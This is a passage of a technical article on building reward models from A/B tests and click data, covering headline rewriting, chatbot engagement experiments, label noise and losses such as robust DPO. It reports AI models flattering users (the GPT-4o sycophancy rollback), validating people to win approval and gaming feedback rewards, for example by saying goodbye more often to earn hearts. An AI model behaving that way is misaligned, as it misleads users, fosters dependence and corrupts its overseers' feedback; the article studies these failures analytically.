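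Those scores are high partly because the pairs were easy. When a similar click-trained model had to pick the best headline in each test, from just over four on average, it succeeded 47% of the time, about the same as a later version of *LOLA*. The comparison between asking a model and training it on clicks is still fair, because both methods were scored on the same pairs. It suggests that hypotheses from a reasoning model need checking against data before anyone trains on them.

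It is less obvious why *K* should reduce clickbait. If *K* is part of the input to both the policy and the reference model, the reference model already assigns higher probability to headlines that follow the hypotheses, so the policy starts closer to where it should end up. But if the learned reward still gives "shocking" the same δ extra points, the exact solution still multiplies the word's odds by 110. The rest of the benefit has to come from a change in what the model learns. Suppose "shocking" often appears in headlines that also have a curiosity gap, and the gap is what attracts readers. A model whose input already identifies the gap can attribute the win to it and give the word less weight.

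Broad hypotheses are also less affected by chance, because whether a headline is about a person matters in thousands of pairs, while a rare word may appear in only a few dozen. This may be why the method helped most when training data were scarce. According to Sudhir's slides, it performed much better than ordinary fine-tuning with only a quarter of the tests.

### What the evaluators preferred

Human evaluators preferred the knowledge-guided headlines 38% of the time and those from ordinary fine-tuning 31.5% of the time (*p* < 0.001), with other answers making up the remaining 30.5%. When evaluators favored one method over the other, they chose the knowledge-guided headlines about 55% of the time, a reliable but modest lead. These headlines also contained less clickbait and hyperbole and used a wider vocabulary, although the researchers had not targeted any of these directly.

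None of this shows that the new headlines would get more clicks. Jung and An point out that readers may dislike clickbait and still click on it. Evaluators who dislike the word "shocking" would favour the new headlines even if these attracted fewer readers. A publisher that wants a good reputation might accept fewer clicks, but only a live A/B test would show how many, if any, it would lose. A click-trained model like Jung and An's could give a first estimate without a live test. However, it would reproduce any preference for sensational wording in the archive, and Jung and An warn that someone could use such a model to optimise clickbait.

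The hypotheses also come from the same archive. A headline can create a curiosity gap, one of the oldest clickbait techniques, by withholding the point of a story without any exaggeration. *K* may therefore remove the crudest signs of Upworthy's style but keep its basic method of withholding the point.

Wang, Sudhir and Zhou found that penalising clickbait directly did not improve every measure at once. Neither did using hypotheses from human experts or from a language model that had not seen the data. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) uses two guide models to steer the headline-writing model as it writes, one towards engaging features and the other away from clickbait. The second guide learned from clickbait that a language model had written using a list of known tactics, so it may miss tactics that are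 not on the list.

### Headlines without a rival

All these methods need at least two headlines for the same article. In *Combining A/A Data and LLMs for Improved Content Evaluation*, Shankar and Fiterau (2024) looked for a way to use headlines tested alone as training examples. An A/A test yields only one headline and its CTR. Alibaba, by contrast, used a repeated group to check its labels.

The method sorts individual headlines into a group with high click rates and a group with low ones. Because the headlines are about different articles, it compares the groups as wholes instead of pairing headlines. Each headline's score is DPO's implicit reward, log(π_θ/π_ref). The goal is for the high group's scores to have second-order stochastic dominance over the low group's, which means that anyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk would choose a random draw from the high group.

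With *F*₊ and *F*₋ for the cumulative distributions of the scores in the two groups, the condition is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{t}F_+(s)\,ds\;\le\;\int_{-\infty}^{t}F_-(s)\,ds\qquad\text{for every }t,$$

and the loss adds up a smoothed measure of the violations. For groups of equal size, there is an easier way to check it. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and the sum of the lowest one, two, three and so on must be at least as large in the high group as in the low group. Suppose the high group scores 1, 2 and 6 and the low group 2, 2 and 3. The high group has the better average, but its lowest score is 1 against 2, so the condition fails. Training then has to raise the weakest good headlines or lower the bad ones, and cannot satisfy the loss by giving one headline an enormous score.

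Unpaired data constrain the reward less, so Shankar and Fiterau added a second penalty for moving away from the reference model, based on the ratio π/π_ref itself instead of its logarithm. In the earlier example, "shocking" became 62 times as common. The KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 4.1, while the new penalty uses 62. The new penalty would therefore be much larger for a rare word that suddenly became common, but neither penalty depends on whether the word is any good.

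Shankar and Fiterau tested the method on Upworthy headlines whose click-through rates differed at *p* = 0.10, a looser filter than the usual 0.05. To imitate A/A data, they kept one headline from some of the tests and ignored the others. When complete pairs were scarce, adding these single headlines raised accuracy at rating existing headlines by almost 5 percentage points. BERT, a much smaller language model, gained little. The researchers caution that a model that rates headlines well may still write them poorly.

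Real A/A data would probably help less. The single headlines in the experiment all came from tests with a detectable difference, so the filter had already removed many of the unremarkable ones. The article's topic is a bigger problem. As with Meta's ads, CTR depends on more than the wording, and only comparing headlines for the same article cancels the effect of the topic. Comparing groups of single headlines therefore works only if popular and unpopular topics are spread evenly between the groups, but sorting by raw click rate tends to put the popular topics in the high group.

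## Chatbots compared on live users

An A/B test of two headlines or product images gives a result about that specific pair, whereas a test of two chatbots compares whole models. The users in each arm have thousands of different conversations, and the company measures something broad, such as how many days they come back. The result may show that model B did better than model A, but not which of B's replies made the difference.

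### One result for thousands of replies

Suppose the library tests two chatbots on its website for a month. The average user asks ten questions, seven about practical matters such as opening hours and three about what to read next. Model A always gives the better practical answer and model B always gives the better recommendation. Getting B's practical answer instead of A's costs 0.01 days of later use, while getting B's recommendation adds 0.05 days. Write *n*ₖ for the number of questions of type *k* and *d*ₖ for the effect of getting B's reply to one of them. If the effects add up, the difference between the arms is

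$$\Delta=\sum_k n_k d_k = 7\times(-0.01)+3\times 0.05=0.08\ \text{days per user}.$$

B wins the test, but if the engineers then have both models answer the same ten questions and mark B's reply as the winner each time, seven of the ten labels will be wrong. The test measured only Δ, and many other combinations of effects also add up to 0.08. Adding users would make the estimate of Δ more precise but would not show which combination is the real one.

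Another fault of these labels is that a reward model can predict all of them by recognising B's style, since B wins every pair. The same was true at Alibaba, where the generated title won every pair. A policy trained on the chatbot labels would mostly learn to resemble B, which the library already has.

The library could learn a little more by grouping users by what they asked before the test. If B's lead came entirely from people who used to ask for recommendations, B is probably better at recommendations. But that result applies to a type of question rather than to any single reply. The two arms don't contain matching replies to compare, because the conversations diverge after the first exchange.

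Scoring each conversation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (2018) describes a chatbot for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one policy and recorded one score for the whole conversation. They ignored scores from returning users, whose earlier conversations might have influenced them. But a good score for a conversation of twenty replies still doesn't show which replies were good.

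### Labels for single replies

The proposal from Fudan University and Tencent avoided this by changing only one round of a conversation, which works best when the other rounds are scripted. Companies with open-ended chatbots have mostly collected users' reactions to individual replies, or had people or language models judge the replies and kept the A/B test as a check.

The chatbot company Chai trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' behaviour and used it to reject low-scoring draft replies (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

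In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the company's AI assistant would get a heart emoji from users. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, but a tenth of the million replies used for training had one. Across ten versions of the assistant from past A/B tests, the model's average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end would make the model useful for screening new versions. However, none of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts.

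When the team trained for hearts alongside helpfulness and safety, the rate rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the new reward and by 28% with a larger one. The smaller gain is uncertain because its confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though the test randomised users, who may each send many prompts.

The assistant also started saying goodbye too often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the large one, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, replies with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation they enjoyed, which credits the farewell for everything before it. A reaction attached to one reply can therefore have the same credit problem as a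 model-level test.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, took the second route for AI search on the Chinese platform RedNote. Fixed rules and language models score each answer, and human experts check and correct the language models' scoring. The reward is a product, *R* = *B* × *U*. *U* is a weighted average of scores for qualities such as conciseness, and *B* combines *m* essential checks, including factual accuracy:

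$$B=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{s_i+\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^{1/m}.$$

Each *s*ᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and the constant δ keeps the product above zero. With three checks and δ = 0.01, an answer that scores 1 on two checks and 0 on the third keeps only about a fifth of its reward, even if it reads well. In a live A/B test, the trained model reduced repeat searches by 2.81% and raised the company's measure of valid consumption by 1.03%. The A/B test evaluated the reward's design but supplied no labels.

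### CharacterFlywheel

Meta's best-documented chatbot system works in much the same way, with human annotators as the main judges. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight between August 2024 and March 2025.

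The preference pairs come from trained annotators. Some read an existing conversation and compare two final replies. Others chat with a character and choose between two replies at every turn. They judge which reply is more engaging, flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. In separate sessions, they test whether the character keeps to its description. The team removes pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model does not learn to score replies just by those features.

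The team trains two reward models on these pairs. The pointwise one is a standard Bradley–Terry model, unlike Nextdoor's pointwise classifier, and its scores guide reinforcement learning. The team uses the pairwise one only for evaluation, as a separate check on a policy trained to score well on the pointwise model.

In an experiment with three annotators per pair, the pairwise model agreed with the annotators' unanimous choices about 73% of the time and the pointwise model about 71%, compared with 67% for both before training. Both models also become less accurate on newer data. A pointwise model trained on data up to September 2024 was right on 72.5% of September's pairs from existing conversations but 57.5% of December's, so the team retrained with new data for each round.

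Users' reactions have a smaller role. The team trained models to predict reactions such as whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but found these models too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, or to a flattering goodbye. The team uses two of the models, those for continuing and for thumbs-up, only to help rank candidate replies, from which it selects examples for fine-tuning.

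The chatbot first learns from these examples, then goes through a small DPO stage for urgent fixes, and finally through reinforcement learning on the pointwise reward. Training covers one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation fixed, which avoids assigning credit across a whole conversation.

### The versions that failed

Each new version went through a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all:

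$$\text{breadth}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar Y_i,\qquad \text{depth}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}.$$

*Ȳ*ᵢ is the share of days on which user *i* was active, *S*ᵢ is the user's total activity, and *A*ᵢ is 1 if that total is above zero. Depth can mislead because the model also affects who counts as active. If 50 users send 20 messages each and a better model attracts five more users who send four each, depth falls by 7% although none of the original 50 sends fewer messages.

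The table shows the changes in engagement alongside the pointwise reward model's win rates, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the new version's reply to the old version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
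| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

According to the paper's introduction, seven of the eight versions improved on both measures, but the detailed results show six. Four of those six (10, 11, 13 and 14) improved significantly on both. Version 8 showed no significant change on either measure, and version 12 significantly reduced depth.

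Nie, Guan and colleagues attribute version 12's failure to over-optimising the reward and conclude that win rates should stay below 65%. Versions 11 and 14 also broke that rule, yet they were among the most successful. The gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. The pairwise model did not detect the problem, and preferred version 12's replies on 66.8% of users' prompts. It was trained on the same kind of annotations as the pointwise model and probably shared its mistakes.

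Across the eight versions, the correlation between the win rate on users' conversations and the change in breadth is only 0.50. It is 0.85 without version 12, but excluding the one failure is bound to raise the correlation, and eight versions is a small sample. Still, the contrast with the heart model's 0.95 is what one would expect if a reward model predicts live results well until someone trains a policy heavily against it.

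### What Meta's A/B tests decided

CharacterFlywheel used A/B tests to compare model versions and training methods. It did not turn the results into preference labels or use them in a loss function. In one test, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several replies to a prompt and reinforces those scoring above the group's average, beat a form of DPO by 1.5% on breadth. In another, training on prompts from the latest model's conversations raised depth by 10.6% compared with training on prompts from older models' conversations.

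Annotators picked the winner of each pair, but the test results still influenced later training indirectly. The team draws its next prompts and annotation tasks from conversations with a deployed version, so the results affected what annotators judged. After version 12's poor result, the team also changed the annotators' guidelines to discourage excessive emojis.

This arrangement makes the A/B test partly independent of the annotators' judgments. Annotators judge single replies, while the test measures what users do over a week, so a model can please annotators without improving its test results. This difference allowed Meta to discover that version 12 had gone wrong.

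### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's tests lacked that independence. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This tendency to please people at the expense of honest advice is usually called sycophancy.

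The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

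Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI released the model because it gave more weight to the positive evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions.

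*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less forgiving account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI ran A/B tests on several candidate versions, and one that employees called HH stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to continue conversations and to validate users. Three employees said this team had created an internal messaging channel to discuss sycophancy before the release, which suggests the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account implies.

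OpenAI used the A/B results only at the end, when choosing which version to release. It had already used thumbs ratings of individual replies in training. The A/B tests also measured thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn approval should do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its advice has improved.

OpenAI first responded, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The reports about HH suggest that this is difficult, since users were also more likely to return daily to the flattering version. Months of data might have shown a different result, but a company that updates its model every few weeks cannot wait that long.

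The company later promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour, even when the A/B results look good.

The withdrawal did not fully remove the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a March version to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered it too sycophantic as well.

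### Engagement and users' welfare

There is a reasonable case for measuring whether users return. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) distinguishes return visits from time spent. A chatbot that solves a problem quickly may shorten the visit but give the user a reason to return with the next problem. Return visits also reflect the needs of actual users, which annotators can misjudge. A chatbot that often refuses harmless requests will presumably lose users. At Meta, needless refusals on users' prompts fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15 while engagement mostly rose, although the team also worked on refusals directly.

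But flattery also brings people back. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those with the endorsing chatbot rated its replies about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again, which is the kind of outcome a company's A/B test records. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, which such a test usually leaves out.

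If a company had run this as an A/B test on ratings and return visits, the endorsing chatbot would probably have won. However, the experiment recorded only intentions after a single conversation, and it had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference could come from people disliking disapproval. An apology also isn't always the right outcome, since some of the participants may have been in the right. Two further experiments avoided this problem by using invented disputes based on cases in which an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong, and they found larger effects.

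Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion but shows causation less clearly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used it more.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a delusion. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, most often through sycophantic agreement. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm. The Decoder notes that this pattern reversed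 in some cases. The study also includes people who sent a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, which a thumbs-up given before sending cannot record.

Problems this rare hardly affect an average. If a new model raised the severe rate by half, from 0.076% to 0.114%, it would affect only 38 more conversations in every 100,000, and users might rate those highly. But a company could detect the increase by running a similar classifier on both arms of its A/B test. By the usual sample-size formula, 80% power requires about 103,000 independent conversations per arm, which is few for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Classification errors and repeated conversations by the same people would increase the number required.

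A company that measures such harm must still decide how many users it is willing to lose to reduce it. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and better at recognising mental health problems, but some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

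When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day, perhaps 100,000 people, and Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among them. These users may have returned daily because GPT-4o suited them unusually well or because they had come to depend on it, and a count of return visits would be the same in either case.

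## How label errors change the learned reward

Chance produces the wrong winner in many preference pairs, even if clicks are the right thing to measure and the platform assigns every user to an arm at random. How much these errors harm the reward model depends on which pairs the platform keeps and how the training loss treats uncertain results.

### Many doubtful labels or a few good ones

Suppose a platform tests 1,000 pairs of texts, each with 2,000 views per arm and a CTR of about 3%. The true relative differences in CTR are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation τ of 10%. With this traffic, the chance error *s* in a measured difference is 18%, so measured differences have a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.18²), or 20.6%. True differences account for only 24% of the variance in measured differences.

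van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, give the formulas for judging a single result under these assumptions. If a text has a measured lead of *g*, its true lead has a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean}=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,g,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{\tau s}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}.$$

The probability that the text is really better is therefore

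$$q=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau\,g}{s\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}\right).$$

A measured lead of 10% gives *q* = 61%. A lead of 35%, just enough for significance at the 5% level, gives *q* = 83%. The table shows the average *q* over the pairs that each labelling rule keeps.

| Labelling rule | Pairs kept | Labels that are right | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead | Worth in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
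| Higher CTR wins | 1,000 | 66% | 16% | 3.9% | 105 |
| Lead of at least 10% | 627 | 73% | 23% | 5.5% | 130 |
| Significant at 5% | 87 | 88% | 44% | 10% | 50 |

The last column uses a result from *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024). If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the paper's method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs with perfect labels. Dividing the number of pairs in each batch by this factor gives a rough value for the batch.

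By this measure, the significance test is the worst of the three rules. It discards 913 pairs, including nearly 590 with correct labels. The 10% margin does best and is close to the ideal margin for this traffic, which is about 11%. With 20,000 views per arm, the ideal would be about 3.5%.

These values are approximate because Chowdhury and colleagues assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. In A/B data, errors are more common in close pairs, where they matter less. When the variant with the higher measured CTR is always labelled the winner, the true difference averages 6% in the wrongly labelled pairs and 9% in the others.

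The same arithmetic helps decide between one big test and many small ones. In the library's example, with true CTRs of 3.0% and 3.3%, the traffic needed for one near-certain label would be enough for 26 smaller tests that are each wrong 29% of the time. Those 26 labels are worth about 4.4 perfect ones, so the small tests are better if the library has 26 different pairs to try. Even smaller tests would add little, since the most this traffic can produce is the equivalent of about five perfect labels.

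### Experiments with filtering

Most experiments on filtering use scores from a model instead of clicks. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on human preferences, used it to find the pairs with the largest score differences, and then trained new reward models on only those pairs. When the reward model was trained on all the data, the resulting version of Llama-2-7B beat the data set's preferred answers 80.1% of the time, according to GPT-4. It won 89.8% of the time with the top 60% of pairs, and at most 80.5% with random subsets. The 89.8% is the best result from several cut-offs, so it may overstate the benefit. Keeping less than about half of the data made the results worse.

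Training on pairs with small score differences also worked badly in two 2025 papers. *Finding the Sweet Spot* reports a win rate of only 34.6% for a model trained on pairs whose scores were one standard deviation apart. Pairs four standard deviations apart usually worked best. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, an image generator produced four images per prompt, which make six pairs. Training on the pair with the largest score difference gave the best results, followed by training on all six pairs, and then by training on the pair with the smallest difference.

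The filter's strictness may matter less. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum score difference from one to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, yet the win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. The study had no unfiltered run, so it can't show whether filtering helped.

A platform should be careful about applying these findings to raw click differences, because a fixed margin like Nextdoor's keeps a larger share of small tests than of large ones. Suppose half the pairs have 500 views per arm and the other half have 20,000. A 10% margin keeps 79% of the small tests and only 38% of the large ones, even though the labels before filtering are correct 59% of the time for small tests and 84% for large ones. It would be better to filter by *q*, which accounts for traffic, or by a first reward model's scores, as Lin and colleagues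 did.

### Exaggerated leads

The winner's measured lead is about 4.2 times its true lead under all three rules in the table, because the ratio, (τ² + s²)/τ², does not depend on filtering. Filtering does increase the absolute error, from about 12 percentage points when every pair is included to 33 points after a significance test.

Van Zwet and Cator prove that, for a pair with a given true difference, the exaggeration grows as the threshold rises and as the test's power falls. The median pair in this batch has a true difference of 6.7%, which the test has about a 7% chance of detecting. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation at 6% power in which significant results overstated the effect by a factor of 9.7 and had the wrong direction 24% of the time.

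Methods that use the size of the lead, such as Alibaba's pair weights and the regression term in JD.com's reward model, need a correction. The simplest correction multiplies each measured lead by τ²/(τ² + s²), which is 0.24 here. This removes the bias if true differences follow a normal distribution, but it shrinks the leads of rare exceptional texts too much.

In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) describe a correction at Meta that shrinks large leads less than uniform shrinkage does. It replaces τ² in the formula with (g² + τ²)/4, so a measured lead of 44% becomes 27% instead of 10%. They tested it on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new users. The average error in predicting the repeat was 0.00128 with the raw estimates, 0.00112 with uniform shrinkage and 0.00101 with the new method. Because the best correction also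 depends on its purpose, *Valuing Winners* (2026) recommends different methods for estimating a chosen winner's effect and for limiting the loss from choosing the wrong version.

### What errors do to a Bradley–Terry fit

If every label has the same chance ε of being wrong, the errors shrink the learned score differences but keep their order. With Δ for the true difference, a Bradley–Terry model trained on unlimited data learns the difference Δ̂ that satisfies

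$$\sigma(\hat\Delta)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

With a label error rate of ε = 20%, the reward model learns a difference of 0.57 when the true difference is 1, and 0.99 when it is 2. The learned difference can't exceed 1.39, but a better output still gets a higher score.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank drafts in the right order. This is exactly true for best-of-N, which picks the same draft after any change to the scores that preserves their order. In reinforcement learning, the sizes of the score differences also matter, because smaller differences act like a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*,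 prove that a reward with the right order still produces a policy better than the reference model, though not necessarily the best one.

In A/B data, the label error rate falls as traffic rises, so the same true difference produces a larger score difference on an item with more traffic. The table shows this for a text with a true lead of 10%.

| Views per arm | Labels that are right | Learned score difference | How much more often the policy writes the better text, β = 1 |
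|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 0.45 | 1.6 times |
| 2,000 | 71% | 0.90 | 2.5 times |
| 20,000 | 96% | 3.20 | 24 times |

A reward model can learn this pattern whenever the input reveals which items are popular, for example through the product category. The policy then changes a lot on popular items and very little on unpopular ones, even though better wording is worth the same on both.

Uneven traffic can even reverse the order in which a model ranks two phrases. Suppose "free delivery" raises CTR by 5% and appears mostly in tests with 20,000 views per arm, while "ships today" raises it by 10% and appears mostly in tests with 500. The labels imply a score difference of 1.45 for "free delivery" and 0.45 for "ships today". A model that applies these values to a new product will score "free delivery" higher, even though it raises CTR less.

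A simple fix is to divide each pair's score difference by its known chance error *s* before applying the logistic function. The smaller *s* in larger tests then accounts for their more reliable labels, so the model can fit those labels without larger scores.

### Soft labels

Instead of naming a winner, the platform can use the probability *q* as a soft label. With Δ for the leading text's score minus the other's, the loss becomes

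$$\mathcal L_{\text{soft}}=-q\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The library's 68 clicks against 58 give *q* = 67% if τ is 10%. A pair like this has less influence than it would with a winner-only label, and nobody has to choose a cut-off.

In the batch of 1,000 pairs, about 65% of the soft labels are below 70% and only 2% are above 90%. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found that DPO with this loss did poorly when most labels were only moderately confident. One problem is that a label of 50% acts like a recorded tie and pushes the two scores together. The paper's alternative multiplies the score difference by 2*q* − 1:

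$$\mathcal L_{\text{geometric}}=-\log\sigma\big((2q-1)\,\Delta\big).$$

An inconclusive pair then has no effect. This worked better in the paper's experiments, which used soft labels from a language model.

The ordinary soft-label loss also makes the traffic problem worse, because soft labels measure the certainty that a text is better, which depends on traffic as well as on the text. For the text with a true lead of 10%, the learned difference is 0.11 with 500 views per arm, 0.39 with 2,000 and 1.95 with 20,000.

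### Losses that assume an error rate

Conservative DPO uses the soft-label loss with the same value, *q* = 1 − ε, for every pair. This limits how confident the model can become, but its score differences are still too small on average. Chowdhury and colleagues designed robust DPO to remove that bias. With *L*(*w*, *l*) for the ordinary loss on a pair and *L*(*l*, *w*) for the loss with the label reversed, the robust loss is

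$$\mathcal L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l)-\varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If the better text in a pair scores 0.3 higher, a correct label adds 0.55 to the ordinary loss. With ε = 29%, the robust loss is 0.35 if the label is right and 1.06 if it is wrong. The average is 0.71 × 0.35 + 0.29 × 1.06 = 0.55, the same as with perfect labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on a model that continues film reviews, after reversing 40% of 10,000 labels. On a scale where the most positive review scores 1, robust DPO scored 0.99, ordinary DPO 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. The same correction works for a separate reward model. PPO scored 0.78 with an ordinary reward model, 0.87 with a conservative one and 0.94 with a robust one.

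Robust DPO is riskier on small data sets. Its loss has no lower limit, so a network that memorises the training pairs can reduce it indefinitely by widening the score differences. The correction also grows quickly with the error rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts typical annotation errors at 5% to 20%, and at those rates the formula divides by 0.9 to 0.6. At the batch's 34% error rate, it divides by 0.32, which also magnifies chance variation.

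A single value of ε does not describe A/B data, in which each pair has its own error rate. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use a loss with a separate rate for each pair:

$$\mathcal L_i=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(\Delta_i)+\varepsilon_i\,\sigma(-\Delta_i)\big].$$

They estimate ε*ᵢ* from features of the texts, but a platform can calculate it from the clicks as 1 − *q*. An inconclusive test then adds the same amount to the loss whatever the scores are, so it has no effect on training. The amount of traffic mainly determines how much weight a pair gets, rather than how large its score difference should be.

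In one set of experiments, long or unusual answers could make a label more likely to be wrong. With 40% of the labels reversed, a model with 1 billion parameters ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly with a new loss, 51.9% with ordinary DPO and 47.7% with robust DPO. The test suited the new method, which estimated errors from the answers' lengths. Training with a wrong assumption about the errors can work worse than training with no assumption about them. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a method that models label noise explicitly did worse than ordinary DPO when the errors depended on length and at least 20% of the labels were wrong.

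Nishimori and colleagues avoid estimating the error rate by using a symmetric loss, for which ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) is a constant *K*. One example is ℓ(Δ) = σ(−Δ). If labels are wrong at rate ε, the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon K,$$

which has its minimum in the same place as the loss on perfect labels. A symmetric loss can therefore recover the right order, but the sizes of its score differences have no direct connection to CTR.

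### Fitting the clicks directly

The platform does not have to turn clicks into labels at all. It can model the CTR of text *y* for item *i* as

$$\log\frac{p_{i,y}}{1-p_{i,y}}=a_i+r(x_i,y),$$

where the intercept *aᵢ* absorbs the item's image, audience and season. With *n* views and *k* clicks for each text, training minimises

$$-\sum_{i,y}\Big[k_{i,y}\log p_{i,y}+(n_{i,y}-k_{i,y})\log(1-p_{i,y})\Big].$$

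A separate intercept for every item would be awkward to fit, but it cancels when clicks are rare and both texts have the same number of views. The probability that any given click came from text A is then approximately *p*_A/(*p*_A + *p*_B), which equals σ(*r*_A − *r*_B). The loss for the pair becomes

$$-k_A\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-k_B\log\sigma(r_B-r_A).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with each click treated as a separate comparison. The library's test counts as 68 wins for B and 58 for A, so the loss on this pair is lowest when B scores log(68/58) = 0.16 higher than A. If A has more views than B, the model adds log(*n*_A/*n*_B) to the score difference to account for the extra views. Ordinary reward-model software works for this if it accepts a weight for each comparison.

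A score difference of 0.1 now predicts about 10% more clicks, whether the item gets 500 views or 20,000. These differences are much smaller than those from winner-only labels, so the penalty β has to be smaller too. With β = 0.1, a text that gets 10% more clicks becomes 2.7 times as likely as an alternative that started out equally likely.

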